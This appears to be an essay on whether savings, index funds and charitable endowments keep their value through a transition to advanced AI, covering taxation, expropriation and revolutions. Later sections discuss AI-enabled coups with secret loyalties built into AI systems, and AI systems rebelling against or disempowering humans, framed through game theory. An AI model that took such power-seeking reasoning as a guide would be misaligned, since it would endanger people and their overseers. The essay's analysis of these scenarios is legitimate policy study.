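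A fixed-rate mortgage gives homeowners some protection against rising interest rates that outright owners lack, because the borrower has in effect issued a long-term bond. If someone borrows at 4% for thirty years and the interest rate then rises to 20%, the remaining payments are worth about 71% less than when the loan began. The bank takes that loss, as long as the homeowner still has an income to make the payments.

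Bare land is different because nobody can make much more of it. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of the median American house ($411,000) would buy over 400 acres. If solar panels and robot factories one day covered the earth, land like that could become very valuable, though Trammell and Patel think this may be a long way off.

Land could keep up without a boom, however. If owners of natural resources kept the roughly 5% of world income they receive now, their rents would grow as fast as the economy, and an owner with a good spread of land would keep the same relative position. But that share was much higher in the distant past, and it fell because the economy grew in ways that used little land.

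### Old owners and new firms

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) uses the decline of landowners as its main precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning aristocracy owned most capital and, in most countries, ran the government. It seemed ideally placed to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed. Yet within one or two hundred years it had lost most of its importance, peacefully in many countries. Industrialists who started with far less grew rich on industrial capital, which earned more than land and was much easier to expand.

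Landowners might have captured the gains anyway by charging manufacturers high prices for sites. Beren argues that they failed because they competed with each other, so a manufacturer could pay roughly the going rent for farmland and keep the difference. Even a united cartel would have struggled, because landowners knew a great deal about farming but little about what a factory could earn on a given site.

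Economists call the modern version of this "displacement". Someone who buys every listed share today owns today's firms but not the ones that people will found next year to compete with them. When total profits grow, part of the growth goes to these new firms. Beren argues that this makes it essentially impossible for existing owners to keep their share of a fast-growing economy. If even 1% of the value goes to new entrants in each round of growth, the original owners' share keeps shrinking. Beren thinks the percentage going to new entrants today is probably above 50%.

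The share of new wealth that goes to newcomers matters more than Beren allows. Suppose the economy doubles in each round and newcomers receive 1% of the new wealth. The original owners then keep 99.5% of their share each round, and halving it would take 138 doublings, far more growth than any transition could contain. If newcomers instead receive half of the new wealth, the original owners keep 75% of their share each round. After five doublings, the economy is 32 times larger and their holdings are 7.6 times larger, but their share has fallen to 24% of what it was. They are much richer but much less important, which is the outcome Beren expects for humans in general as AI systems build up wealth of their own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the reassuring part of this point, that some people would by default keep owning capital with a significant income even after human labour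 had lost its value.

Savers with equally good AI advice could still earn different returns, because some are not allowed to buy certain investments. Index funds cover listed companies, but Beren points out that nobody can buy a share in every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. In the frozen-wealth scenario that Astral Codex Ten disputes, these limits are missing, and everyone earns the same return because everyone has roughly equally good AI advisers.

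According to Trammell and Patel, privately held firms owned 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and own 19% now. Someone who had held every listed share throughout would have gone from owning 92% of that capital to owning 81%, a relative loss of about an eighth over a quarter of a century. That overstates the damage, since private buyers who took over listed firms had to pay the shareholders. So the loss from the shift to private ownership has been small, perhaps half a percent a year. It would need to speed up a great deal to ruin an index investor during a short transition.

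The shift toward firms staying private might well speed up. Trammell and Patel attribute it mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can pay experts to examine a secret design and a small one can't, so the large investor will offer more for the firm. If AI makes such secrets a larger part of what firms are worth, more of the fastest growth will take place before the public can buy in. Extreme inequality would also give firms less reason to list, because few would go to the trouble for access to everyone else's small savings. But AI could counter the shift by making it cheaper to value a firm or to pool many small investments.

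AI companies have sold most of their equity to raise the enormous sums they needed for computers, which favours outside investors more than Beren's history would suggest. Industrialists often began with a small loan and one factory, then expanded out of profits, so they kept most of what they built. Anthropic's co-founders, by contrast, have kept only about 13% of their company. Firms founded later, with AI doing the work, may need far less outside money.

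### What happens to the firms in an index

Aschenbrenner forecasts much more severe displacement in his letter. A Chinese account of it, 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), reports his view that 80% of the companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, will lose most of their value. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), describes the mechanism. Aschenbrenner estimates that American non-financial firms are worth about $77 trillion, of which about $44 trillion reflects staff expertise and intellectual property that do not appear in their accounts. If an AI can reproduce that expertise for a few dollars, investors should stop paying for it.

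The forecast is less dire for index fund holders than it sounds, because the 80% is a share of companies, and a small number of giants make up most of the index by value. Suppose the failing firms account for a third of the index's value and lose three quarters of that value. The index would then fall by a quarter, which strong growth among the surviving firms could easily make up. But for the index to keep pace with a twentyfold rise in world wealth, the survivors would have to become nearly thirty times as valuable.

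The largest firms could lose out too. Landymore quotes Aschenbrenner's judgement that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" if AI goes on speeding up AI research. This is consistent with the rising rents for Nvidia's H100 chips that Patel described, because if AI systems can design chips as good as Nvidia's, chips may stay scarce while the income goes to whoever owns the chips, the memory or the factories.

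It is unclear which part of the AI industry will keep the profits. Trammell and Patel observe that most of the profits from a new technology have usually gone to owners of the things it makes more useful, rather than to its inventors. Railways mostly enriched people who bought and sold the goods they carried, although rail companies did better than the average firm. Aschenbrenner disagrees about AI, comparing the leading laboratories to makers of jet engines, which can set their own prices because so few firms can build the product. His evidence includes Anthropic's revenue, which grew from $1 billion a year in early 2025 to $81 billion a year by October 2026. That growth shows strong demand, but a large part of the revenue goes to pay for computers and is not profit.

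### Do prices already include the gains?

Buying assets that will gain from advanced AI helps a saver only if their prices do not already reflect those gains. In the Forethought episode, MacAskill and Davidson argue that the market does not seem to have priced in transformative AI, which is why they think returns of 10 to 100 times are plausible. If it had, today's buyers would pay for the gains in advance and earn an ordinary return.

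Aschenbrenner agrees. According to 凤凰网, he calculates that American share prices reflect only 0.3 to 0.6 times the AI progress of a normal year. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualized revenue of over $1 trillion by the end of 2027, while professional investors generally expect between $120 billion and $200 billion from Anthropic alone. Aschenbrenner has a large stake in being right, and he concedes that one of his key forecasts, of how fast Claude will automate Anthropic's own research, rests on a curve he assumed rather than fitted to data.

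Investors' beliefs about AI are hard to infer from share prices. A low price might mean that investors doubt the technology, that they expect very fast growth and the high interest rates that come with it, or that they expect firms not yet founded to take the profits. High prices are ambiguous too, because people who fear losing their wages to AI have a reason to buy AI shares as insurance and accept a lower return, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. Long-term interest rates are a clearer test, because an expectation of fast growth should raise them whoever ends up with the profits. Aschenbrenner's letter describes the collapse of long bonds as still to come, which implies that he thinks lenders have not yet priced in fast growth.

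How plausible the promised return is also depends on total world wealth. A tenfold gain on Anthropic's launch value of $1.5 trillion would make it worth $15 trillion, or about 3% of present world wealth. A hundredfold gain would make it worth $150 trillion, or 30%, which is plausible only if the whole world becomes much richer. If the world's wealth grew twentyfold, a hundredfold gain would multiply an investor's share of that wealth by five, and a tenfold gain would halve it, as in the foundation's case.

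Smaller and earlier investments have more room to grow. Situational Awareness bought into Anthropic in early 2025, and 凤凰网 reports that the stake has since risen about 14.8 times. For someone who bought at the November 2026 offer price to do as well, Anthropic would have to reach a valuation of about $22 trillion. The public could invest only after much of the growth had happened, which fits Trammell and Patel's argument about private firms.

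### Right about AI, and nearly ruined

The fund Situational Awareness is the closest thing to an experiment on whether foresight about AI protects wealth. Aschenbrenner started it in 2024, the year he published an essay predicting AGI by 2027. According to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026), the fund invested in the physical parts of the AI industry, such as chips, memory, data centres and power. It also bet against business software companies by borrowing their shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. It returned 439% after fees in the first half of 2026.

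Much of that came from borrowed money. 虎嗅网 reports that the fund's holdings were four times its own capital. At that ratio, a 25% fall wipes out the investors' capital. Since it also reports that the main holdings fell by more than 30% in a month, the ratio can't have applied to the whole portfolio, but it was clearly high. In July, AI shares dropped while the software shares the fund had bet against rose, so it lost on both bets.

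The banks that had lent to the fund then demanded more cash as security, forcing it to sell. Citadel, Ken Griffin's firm, bought most of the public holdings (Fortune, 2026). These holdings came to about $16 billion, and the sale took under 36 hours (张, *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*). Citadel paid about 10% less than the market price. Several of the shares rebounded the day after the deal, and within about a week SanDisk, a maker of memory chips, had risen nearly 30% (杨, *抄底Situational Awareness后，Citadel旗舰基金单月急涨6%*, citing Bloomberg).

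The fund lost 67% in July and 65% over the third quarter, but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*. Investors who backed the same view of AI through the fund therefore had very different results depending on when they invested. One who put in $100 at the start of January had about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September. One who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 at the end of September, and would need the fund to nearly triple to recover the loss.

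According to 虎嗅网's summary, Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his work on valuing companies, thought the problem was that conviction had led the fund to take positions that were too large, not that it had bet on AI. This seems the right lesson to draw from July, because the shares recovered but the fund no longer owned them. An investor with the same holdings and no debt would have had an awful month and then a rebound. The episode does not show that Aschenbrenner's longer-term forecasts are right, since a few good days for memory chips are little evidence of whether four fifths of large companies will lose most of their value.

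张 reports that late one Wednesday night, under pressure from its lenders, the fund even agreed to sell its Anthropic stake for $3.5 billion, but pulled out the next morning. Anthropic listed on the stock market less than four months later. Debt can force a sale like that when the lender may demand cash as soon as prices fall, and hedge funds usually borrow on those terms. A bank can't demand early repayment of an ordinary thirty-year mortgage just because house prices have dropped. Aschenbrenner has stopped borrowing for now, but Dina reports that he may borrow again one day, at lower levels.

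## Would governments or new rulers leave existing owners in place?

Holding the right shares through the transition helps a saver only if whoever is in charge afterwards still treats those shares as the saver's property. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi expects that if voters still control the government while wealth becomes extremely concentrated, they will tax the largest fortunes heavily or confiscate them. If voters have lost control, he argues, whoever replaced them decides, and old owners have no special influence over that decision. His default guess is that AI systems would be deciding by then. If a small group of people stayed in charge, he expects that most such groups would redistribute some wealth, leave it extremely unequal, and hold on to power.

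### Is there a case in between?

Savers would do best in some middle case, in which voters keep control but ask little of owners, or new rulers see no reason to interfere with share ownership. Zvi suggests voters might ask little because the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort.

The more world wealth grows, the smaller the tax could be. Paying 8 billion people $50,000 a year each would cost $400 trillion a year. In the earlier example, world wealth grew twentyfold to $10,000 trillion, so a flat tax on all wealth would have to be 4% a year. After ten years, a taxed holding would be a third smaller than an untaxed one. If world wealth grew a hundredfold, the rate would be 0.8% and the loss about 8%. Most governments would presumably pay only their own citizens, which would be cheap for a country that owned many of the world's machines and very hard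 for one that owned few.

L Rudolf L doubts that governments would redistribute much beyond a basic income. The essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that attributes the large past falls in inequality to total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Deliberate political choice has hardly ever been enough to cause such a fall. Rudolf also expects countries and companies to be competing over AI at the time, and to need investors too much to antagonise them.

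This is a fair reason to think that democracies would stop short of equality, but they would still need to tax owners. Governments in rich countries now raise a large part of their revenue from wages. If wages dwindle, even a government with no interest in reducing inequality would have to tax owners' income, wealth or spending to fund its army and pensions. Those taxes could be light, but it is hard to see how a state could function without them.

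It is also unclear whether voters would keep control. Some people argue that workers won the vote because industry needed them, and would lose it once industry didn't. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which AI may give to many people, and that societies could deliberately keep power shared, much as people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on their essay, points out that an engineered virus threatens people far more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A state with reason to fear its citizens would also have reason to want fewer of them. Kulveit has the stronger argument, and savers are unlikely to be safe in a society whose politics depends on threats of sabotage.

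A less alarming reason for optimism is that nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. Rich taxpayers accept this partly because their own taxes pay for the courts that would punish anyone who cheated.

### What each legal route would do to a charitable fund

That observation about transfers comes from *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), which sorts proposals for sharing the gains by how much control citizens would have over the machines. With a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash and private owners keep their companies. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, which can vote and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives shares to citizens directly. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine each citizen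 also holding a "kill switch" for some valuable piece of equipment, so that people could withhold machines as strikers withhold labour. Even an unused switch would lower the value of a share in the equipment.

Trammell and Ho deliberately set aside how the state raises the money, but this matters more to an existing owner than how the state hands it out. For example, a charitable fund of $1 billion might earn 20% a year above inflation for ten years. The rates below are only illustrations and ignore charities' exemptions.

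| Route | The fund after ten years |
|---|---|
| No new measures | $6.2 billion |
| Tax of 2% a year on holdings | $5.1 billion |
| Tax of 30% on investment returns | $3.7 billion |
| Inheritance tax | $6.2 billion, because a fund doesn't die |
| Duty to spend 15% of assets a year | $1.2 billion, after $2.0 billion in grants |
| Consumption tax of 25% | $6.2 billion, which buys what $5.0 billion would have bought |
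| Public wealth fund takes 5% of every company | $5.9 billion |
| Public wealth fund takes 50% of every company | $3.1 billion |
| Nationalisation without compensation | Nothing |

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a high and progressive tax on capital, with higher rates on larger holdings. The form of the tax would matter more as returns rose. Today a 2% tax on holdings and a 30% tax on returns have fairly similar effects. At a 5% return, the tax on holdings leaves a holding 18% smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and the tax on returns leaves it 13% smaller. At a 100% return, the tax on holdings still leaves it 18% smaller, but the tax on returns leaves it 80% smaller. A tax on returns that seems moderate today would therefore become very severe in a fast transition, without any change in the law.

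The same arithmetic makes a charity's tax exemption very valuable. If returns were 100% a year and taxed at 30%, an exempt fund would grow to five times the size of a taxed one in ten years. Rich people and legislators would both notice. In 2025 the United States Congress raised the top tax rate on the investment income of the richest universities from 1.4% to 8%. The House of Representatives also voted for a rate of up to 10% on the largest private foundations, but the final law left that provision out. A legislature can withdraw an exemption by majority vote, and a progressive tax without one would fall hardest on the funds that had grown most.

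Of the ways governments might take wealth, inheritance tax is the mildest for a charity. Trammell and Patel favour it because people seem to care less about their heirs' money than their own, and about half of what they leave is left only because they die sooner than they had planned for. Taxing it would therefore discourage saving less than other taxes would. Zvi objects that the very rich may stop dying. As long as they do die, and bequests to charity stay exempt, the tax encourages them to leave money to foundations. At a rate of 40%, leaving $100 to charity costs the heirs only $60.

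Compulsory spending would hurt patient philanthropy most. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring individuals to spend a minimum each year, as American foundations already must. If the state confiscates whatever people fail to spend as required, the rule works as a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. Unlike a tax, such a rule would leave a charity all its money to use, but the charity would lose the choice of when to use it. Zvi doubts that anyone could define "spending" well enough to enforce this, and expects enormous waste if they tried. A charity that wanted to wait could exploit a vague definition, for instance by granting money to another charity that also waits.

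Other taxes would depend on what the fund owned or bought. Land might keep pace with growth, as discussed in the previous section, but it is also what many economists would most like to tax, because owners can't move it abroad or make less of it. Trammell and Patel note that nobody would be willing to own land if the yearly tax exceeded the rent. A tax just below the rent would still leave the owner with almost nothing. A consumption tax would apply only when the fund bought something, so it would lower b in the formula V = p × s × b.

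*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares these measures using a model in which production needs both physical capital and thinking, done by people or AI. Once AI can do all the essential thinking, software becomes plentiful, and computers, robots and other machines become the bottleneck. Nearly all income then goes to their owners. A "token tax" on the use of AI models might raise a lot at first but would later become insignificant. Only measures that redistribute the machines or the income from them would reduce inequality for long. Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a basic income paid for by taxes on capital and linked to what capital earns. If governments took this advice, taxes would fall most heavily on the assets that gained most from the transition.

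Growiec and colleagues also consider the limiting case in which a tax takes all income from capital. Incomes are then as equal as if the state had divided the machines equally, but the old owners keep their shares. In that case, a charity could lose all the income from its shares without anyone formally seizing them, and it would still be their registered owner.

Nationalisation might leave owners better off than milder-sounding measures if the state paid compensation. A fund that received a fair market price could buy other assets, but it would miss all later growth in the company. If share prices understate the coming gains, as the Forethought episode and Aschenbrenner both argue, that price would also be far too low.

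### What governments and companies have proposed

OpenAI published a set of policy proposals on 6 April 2026, including a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company wants governments to raise more of their revenue from capital, for instance through higher taxes on company profits and the richest people's capital gains, or special measures aimed at lasting profits from AI. The proposals also include a tax tied to automation. Companies rarely suggest new taxes on their own shareholders, but one that expects taxes anyway has reason to help choose them. OpenAI calls the ideas early and exploratory on its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and an April article in Fortune (2026) cites the economist Lucia Velasco's point that OpenAI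 is one of the least neutral parties in the debate.

Altman later went further and floated giving 5% of OpenAI to a fund that would pay dividends to the government and to citizens, according to a Financial Times report summarised in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. He reportedly wanted every leading AI company to do the same. Senator Bernie Sanders has a rival plan for an AI wealth fund, which OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* describes as a 50% tax paid in stock.

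Both plans would directly affect the charitable money described earlier, because roughly $415 billion of it is in OpenAI and Anthropic shares. If each company issued new shares until the public owned 5% of it, charities would lose about $21 billion. If the public owned half, they would lose about $208 billion. In the June debate hosted by Patel, the economist Trammell said that the government should probably raise a broad tax and use it to buy shares for everyone. He hoped that no populist plan would instead expropriate "some particular company that everyone happens to know about", a description that fits both OpenAI and Anthropic.

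Public funds that own shares are already common. The Fulcrum counts twenty American states with one, including Alaska ($78 billion) and Texas ($56 billion). A July 2026 article in Fortune reports that Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and other countries have begun to plan funds focused on AI. Most of the state funds grew out of oil revenue, so the states did not have to take shares from anyone. A government that wants a large stake in AI has no such income and must tax, borrow or ask for a gift.

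Even a modest wealth tax could rise. In the same debate, Patel worried that no wealth tax would stay at 0.5%, because the American income tax also started low. The top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1913, when the tax began, to 77% by 1918, because the country had gone to war. An annual tax of 0.5% on holdings would cost a fund about 5% of its value over ten years, while a 3% tax would cost it 26%.

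### What taxing wealth would cost

One reason governments today hesitate to tax the rich heavily is that they want people to work hard and start companies. Trammell and Patel argue that this reason disappears once machines do the work. Voters also tend to think that income from capital, especially inherited capital, is less deserved than income from work. Trammell and Patel therefore expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts.

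But reducing saving would do more damage than it does now. In an economy that depends on workers, long-run growth comes mostly from better technology, and a lower saving rate does not permanently slow it. In an economy where machines build machines, saving sets the rate of growth. Suppose capital earns 30% a year and owners reinvest 80% of that, so the economy grows 24% a year. If a tax takes a third of the return and the recipients spend all of it, growth drops to 16%. After ten years the economy is 4.4 times its original size instead of 8.6 times. Everyone might still be better off than today, but a government competing with another country would be at a disadvantage.

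Competition between countries is the main obstacle to taxing capital. People care much more about where they live than where their money is, so a tax on capital drives investment abroad faster than a tax on wages drives away workers. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal capital in two countries who puts all new investment into one after the other raises its tax. At a return of 5% a year, they say, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes no more than a year.

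With $100 million in each country and a 5% return, the investor earns $10 million in the first year. Adding the $100 million needed for a two-to-one ratio takes a little over eight years with compounding. At a 100% return, the $200 million doubles within a year, and all the growth goes to the low-tax country. The investor then has $300 million there and $100 million in the other country. That ratio is three to one, so Trammell and Patel's figure is somewhat cautious.

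Their example leaves out wear and tear, which would speed up the shift to the low-tax country. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, as in the earlier example, and the investor replaces worn-out machines only in the low-tax country, the $100 million in the high-tax one shrinks to $70 million after a year. Even if the investor's total wealth grew by only 5%, to $210 million, $140 million of it would then be in the low-tax country, twice as much as in the high-tax one.

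Capital still has to go where skilled workers are, which limits what a tax haven can attract. Robot factories could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or space. Larger countries can now bully havens with little harm to themselves. In 2010, for example, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. But if growth follows capital, a haven might soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. A country that started with 5% of the world's capital and grew 60% a year while the rest grew 20% would overtake the rest of the world combined in about ten years.

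Trammell and Patel conclude that a lasting tax on capital would need much stronger international coordination than exists now, and hope that AI might help with monitoring and enforcement. Zvi sees capital's mobility as less of an obstacle. Major powers can impose capital controls and pressure smaller countries, and he thinks they could tax the whole planet if they really wanted to. But in his reading of past cases, most rich people complain and stay when a government raises taxes on income or realised gains, but leave with their capital when it taxes wealth.

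Who has the better case probably depends on timing. In the first years, the most valuable machines would be in a few countries, would be hard to move, and would need chips that only a few factories make. A government could tax what was already there before the owners could react, and might hurry to do so for fear that capital would soon leave. Later, owners' threats to move their capital abroad would be more believable, and schemes that do not depend on where the machines are would hold up better. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution to a public fund on its domestic sales, and another to sell permits for building robots and computers, so that the state collects the money before the machines exist.

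A charity might gain little from other owners' freedom to move abroad. It could buy foreign shares, but its legal status ties it to the country where it is registered, and that country's legislature can tax whatever it owns. The charity would benefit only if fear of losing billionaires kept tax rates low for everyone.

### Rulers who do not need supporters

Someone who seizes power usually needs thousands of people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. People who run AI projects could also build secret loyalties into systems that others later use, including military robots. Either could happen in an established democracy. According to Forethought's summary, the most likely plotters are leaders of the most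 advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

How new rulers would treat existing property is guesswork, but their positions suggest some differences. The head of an AI company would probably own a large part of it, and so would benefit from laws that protect shareholders, at least until those laws protected rivals. A president or general with no such stake could reassign ownership without losing any wealth of their own. In either case, owners' closeness to the ruler might matter more than how much they own. A fund that buys mosquito nets might survive because nobody in power cared about it, while a fund that pays for independent courts, journalists or campaigns to restrain AI would be a threat to the ruler. Altruists who want to influence the transition to advanced AI therefore face more danger from a coup than their wealth alone would suggest.

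A war over AI would first endanger claims held across borders. During the First World War the United States seized the American property of German companies, and in 1918 it auctioned off the American business of Bayer, the maker of aspirin, to an American firm. China could likewise seize an American fund's shares in a Chinese robot maker, and the United States could seize a Chinese fund's shares in American AI companies. War would also threaten the machines themselves, particularly the plants in Taiwan that make most of the world's advanced chips. The winners' own citizens would pay heavily as well, as the income tax of 1918 suggests.

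### Would there still be prices?

In a command economy, a central planner, human or AI, allocates resources without markets. If this system replaced markets, whether after a coup or because it worked better, people might have nothing to spend their savings on. Past planners failed largely because they could not gather and process enough information about the whole economy. MacAskill has suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would make this easier, especially in an autocracy where all the AI systems obeyed the same ruler.

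Rudolf thinks prices would most likely survive. However fast growth was, resources would still be finite, so something would have to decide who got them. If many separate parties own things and want to trade, prices are the natural way to decide, because each party can compare what a thing is worth to it with what others will pay. Humans might never see those prices if AI systems did the trading. The exception would be a single AI system that planned everything, which Rudolf considers possible but not the most likely outcome.

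A reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter distinguishes two functions of prices. They help to work out an efficient allocation of resources, which a powerful enough computer might do by itself. They also reveal what people value, because someone who pays for a thing gives up something else for it. A planner that could allocate resources efficiently without prices would still need another way to learn what people want, perhaps by questioning or observing them. An autocrat's planner might ignore what it learned.

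Rudolf's argument shows at most that some kind of money would exist, not that the old money would be accepted. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital but AI entrepreneurs still compete, experiment and respond to local prices. Citizens receive cash and spend it as they like. Because there are no private shareholders, a saver who brought a portfolio into this economy would have nothing to sell, even though people could still buy goods.

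### Two revolutions

The French Revolution took property selectively. In November 1789 the National Assembly nationalized the Catholic Church's lands, usually estimated at 6% to 10% of the country, and then sold them. Historians commonly estimate that nobles lost only about a fifth of their land. Most of the nobles who lost land had fled abroad, and in 1825 the restored monarchy compensated their families. In 1797 the government replaced two thirds of its debt with certificates that soon became almost worthless, so people who had lent to the state kept about a third of their claim. The revolution's paper money lost practically all its value.

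The Church lost more property to the French revolutionaries than any other owner. It was also closer to a modern foundation than any noble family was, because it held property permanently for a purpose. The revolutionaries took hospitals' endowments too, in 1794, and returned the unsold part in 1796. Their charitable purposes did not protect these owners, and having no heirs or army may have made them easier targets.

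Property owners in Russia lost almost everything after the revolution. The Bolsheviks abolished the landlords' estates without compensation on taking power in November 1917, nationalised the banks within weeks, and cancelled the old state's debts early in 1918. Inflation destroyed the value of cash, and by 1924 one new rouble replaced 50 billion of the old ones. Many French families had put their savings into Russian bonds. They waited until the 1990s for a settlement, in which Russia paid France $400 million, a small fraction of what they had lent. Market prices returned when Lenin allowed markets again in 1921, but the bonds stayed void, which shows the gap in Rudolf's argument.

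The risk could be greater than these cases suggest. The French revolutionaries needed officers, officials and buyers with cash, many of whom were property owners, and they had to find land through local records that neighbours could hide or dispute. Rulers with AI could do without the owners' help and search an electronic share register in seconds. An estate also needed someone who knew how to run it, but automated companies would run just as well without the fund that held their shares.

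The French and Russian revolutions could also make the risk to owners look too large, since people remember them partly because so much property changed hands. Many coups replace the government and leave shareholders alone. Both revolutionary governments were also desperate. France took the Church's land because the state was nearly bankrupt, and Russian peasants wanted land in order to eat. A ruler whose machines doubled in number every year would need other people's property much less, since seizing a fortune as large as the ruler's own would gain only one year of growth. This is more reassuring for small owners who pose no threat than for a charity with $200 billion in shares of the company that built the machines.

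## Would advanced AI systems respect human ownership?

Property rights hold only against those who choose to respect them or can be forced to. Voters, presidents and generals at least grow up with the idea of property, but if AI systems came to run the economy and hold most of the power, they would decide whether to respect it. Many people who think about AI find it strange that economists take the answer for granted, and Zvi's *Dos Capital* collects several of their reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, compares a legal claim against such an AI to waving a card that reads "I OWN YOU" in crayon at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that ownership can survive changes this large, since it has not done so in the past. Jan Kulveit describes two stages of wishful thinking. People first tell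 themselves that their labour will always be valuable, and when they give that up, they tell themselves that their AI shares will be valuable because property will always stay "sacred and human".

All three objections concern a conditional prediction. Trammell and Patel ask who would end up owning the world if AI helped to lock in a stable order in which ownership still meant something. A world where AI systems ignored human claims falls outside that question, so it would not refute them. It still matters to a saver, because the chance that the condition holds is a large part of p in V = p × s × b. Zvi also complains that the essay leaves several of its conditions unstated. Besides remaining the main owners, humans would have to invest sensibly while machines outthought them, and others would have to honour human claims indefinitely, however large those claims grew.

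### Why AI systems might want property law

AI systems can read contracts. If there were many of them with different aims, meaning outcomes they reliably steer towards, they would have to settle who may use which chips, power stations and land. People already use property law to settle such questions.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer law to values* (2009) that robots will respect human savings if they use one body of law both among themselves and with humans. Someone choosing a country to retire to, he wrote, would look for people they liked, low prices and protection from theft, rather than study how its citizens answer surveys about their values. He thinks humans will be in the same position once robots are vastly more capable than they are, because they will have few skills to sell and will mostly need the robots to respect their savings. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he adds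 that people developed trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others who look, talk and act differently.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, compares what someone gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing them. AI that shared its owners' aims would clearly be better than AI that merely traded fairly. But the two are compatible, and a saver with no say over how companies train AI has more reason to care whether the law would hold if the training went wrong.

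Hanson gives a better explanation of why humans would want a shared law than of why robots would keep one. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, tries to explain why robots would keep it. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. His main example is Alaska, where all the property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. They hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly, Assadi argues, because every other owner would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose what they earn stop working and investing, which leaves less to buy, even for those who took the property.

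Assadi's evidence for the size of that cost is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks extended their seizures from landlords' estates and banks to industry and peasants' crops, and banned private trade. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half of their people. A world war and a civil war caused some of this decline, so the figures overstate the effect of the seizures alone. There is little doubt that the policy did harm, though, since Lenin himself abandoned it.

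On this view, secure property is a focal point, meaning an arrangement that everyone keeps to because they expect everyone else to. It doesn't require AI systems to like humans, fear them or need their labour. It can restrain even the "paperclip maximiser", the standard example of an AI with an alien goal, which is to have as many paperclips exist as possible. Suppose it could buy 100 tonnes of paperclips by working and investing, or rebel with a 10% chance of getting 500 tonnes and a 90% chance of getting none. Rebellion would yield 50 tonnes on average, so the AI would do better to work. If the law let it own nothing, working would yield no paperclips, and rebellion would be the better choice however poor the odds.

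### What the proposal for AI property rights involves

That last step is why Assadi wants AI systems to have property of their own, and two academics reached a similar conclusion by another route. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that humans and advanced AI systems are now heading into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does. Made-up payoffs show the structure:

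| Payoff to one side | If the other keeps the peace | If the other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Attacking gives a side 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stayed peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AI systems the basic private rights that corporations have: to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. Humans and AI systems could then make many small, valuable trades, and an attacker would lose all the later ones. Suppose each side gets 3 from every year of peace, while an attacker gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year. Peace is then better for both sides as long as each sees more than a 50% chance, each year, that the relationship will last another year.

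Peace is harder to sustain when humans have less to offer. If the AI side's yearly gain from peace falls to 1.2, that chance has to be at least 95%, and if the gain falls below 1, no chance is high enough. Salib and Goldstein assume that AI systems will still want to buy human labour, for example to maintain data centres. Assadi drops that assumption and expects humans to end up living only on income from what they own, so his argument depends entirely on AI systems' fear for their own property.

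Assadi would give rights only to systems whose goals stay consistent over time, which in his view excluded the leading models of early 2026. Humans could still own land and companies, including AI companies, but not the AI systems themselves. In a podcast interview, *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) asked him why a company would spend a fortune training a system that is then free to keep its wages. Assadi answered that a company would do so if it was confident that the system would choose to hand the wages over, so only developers who had learned to build such systems would profit. He also offered a compromise in which the developer holds a partial stake in what its AI earns. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that aligned AI systems could donate their income to the people they are aligned with, so people would lose little by letting them keep it.

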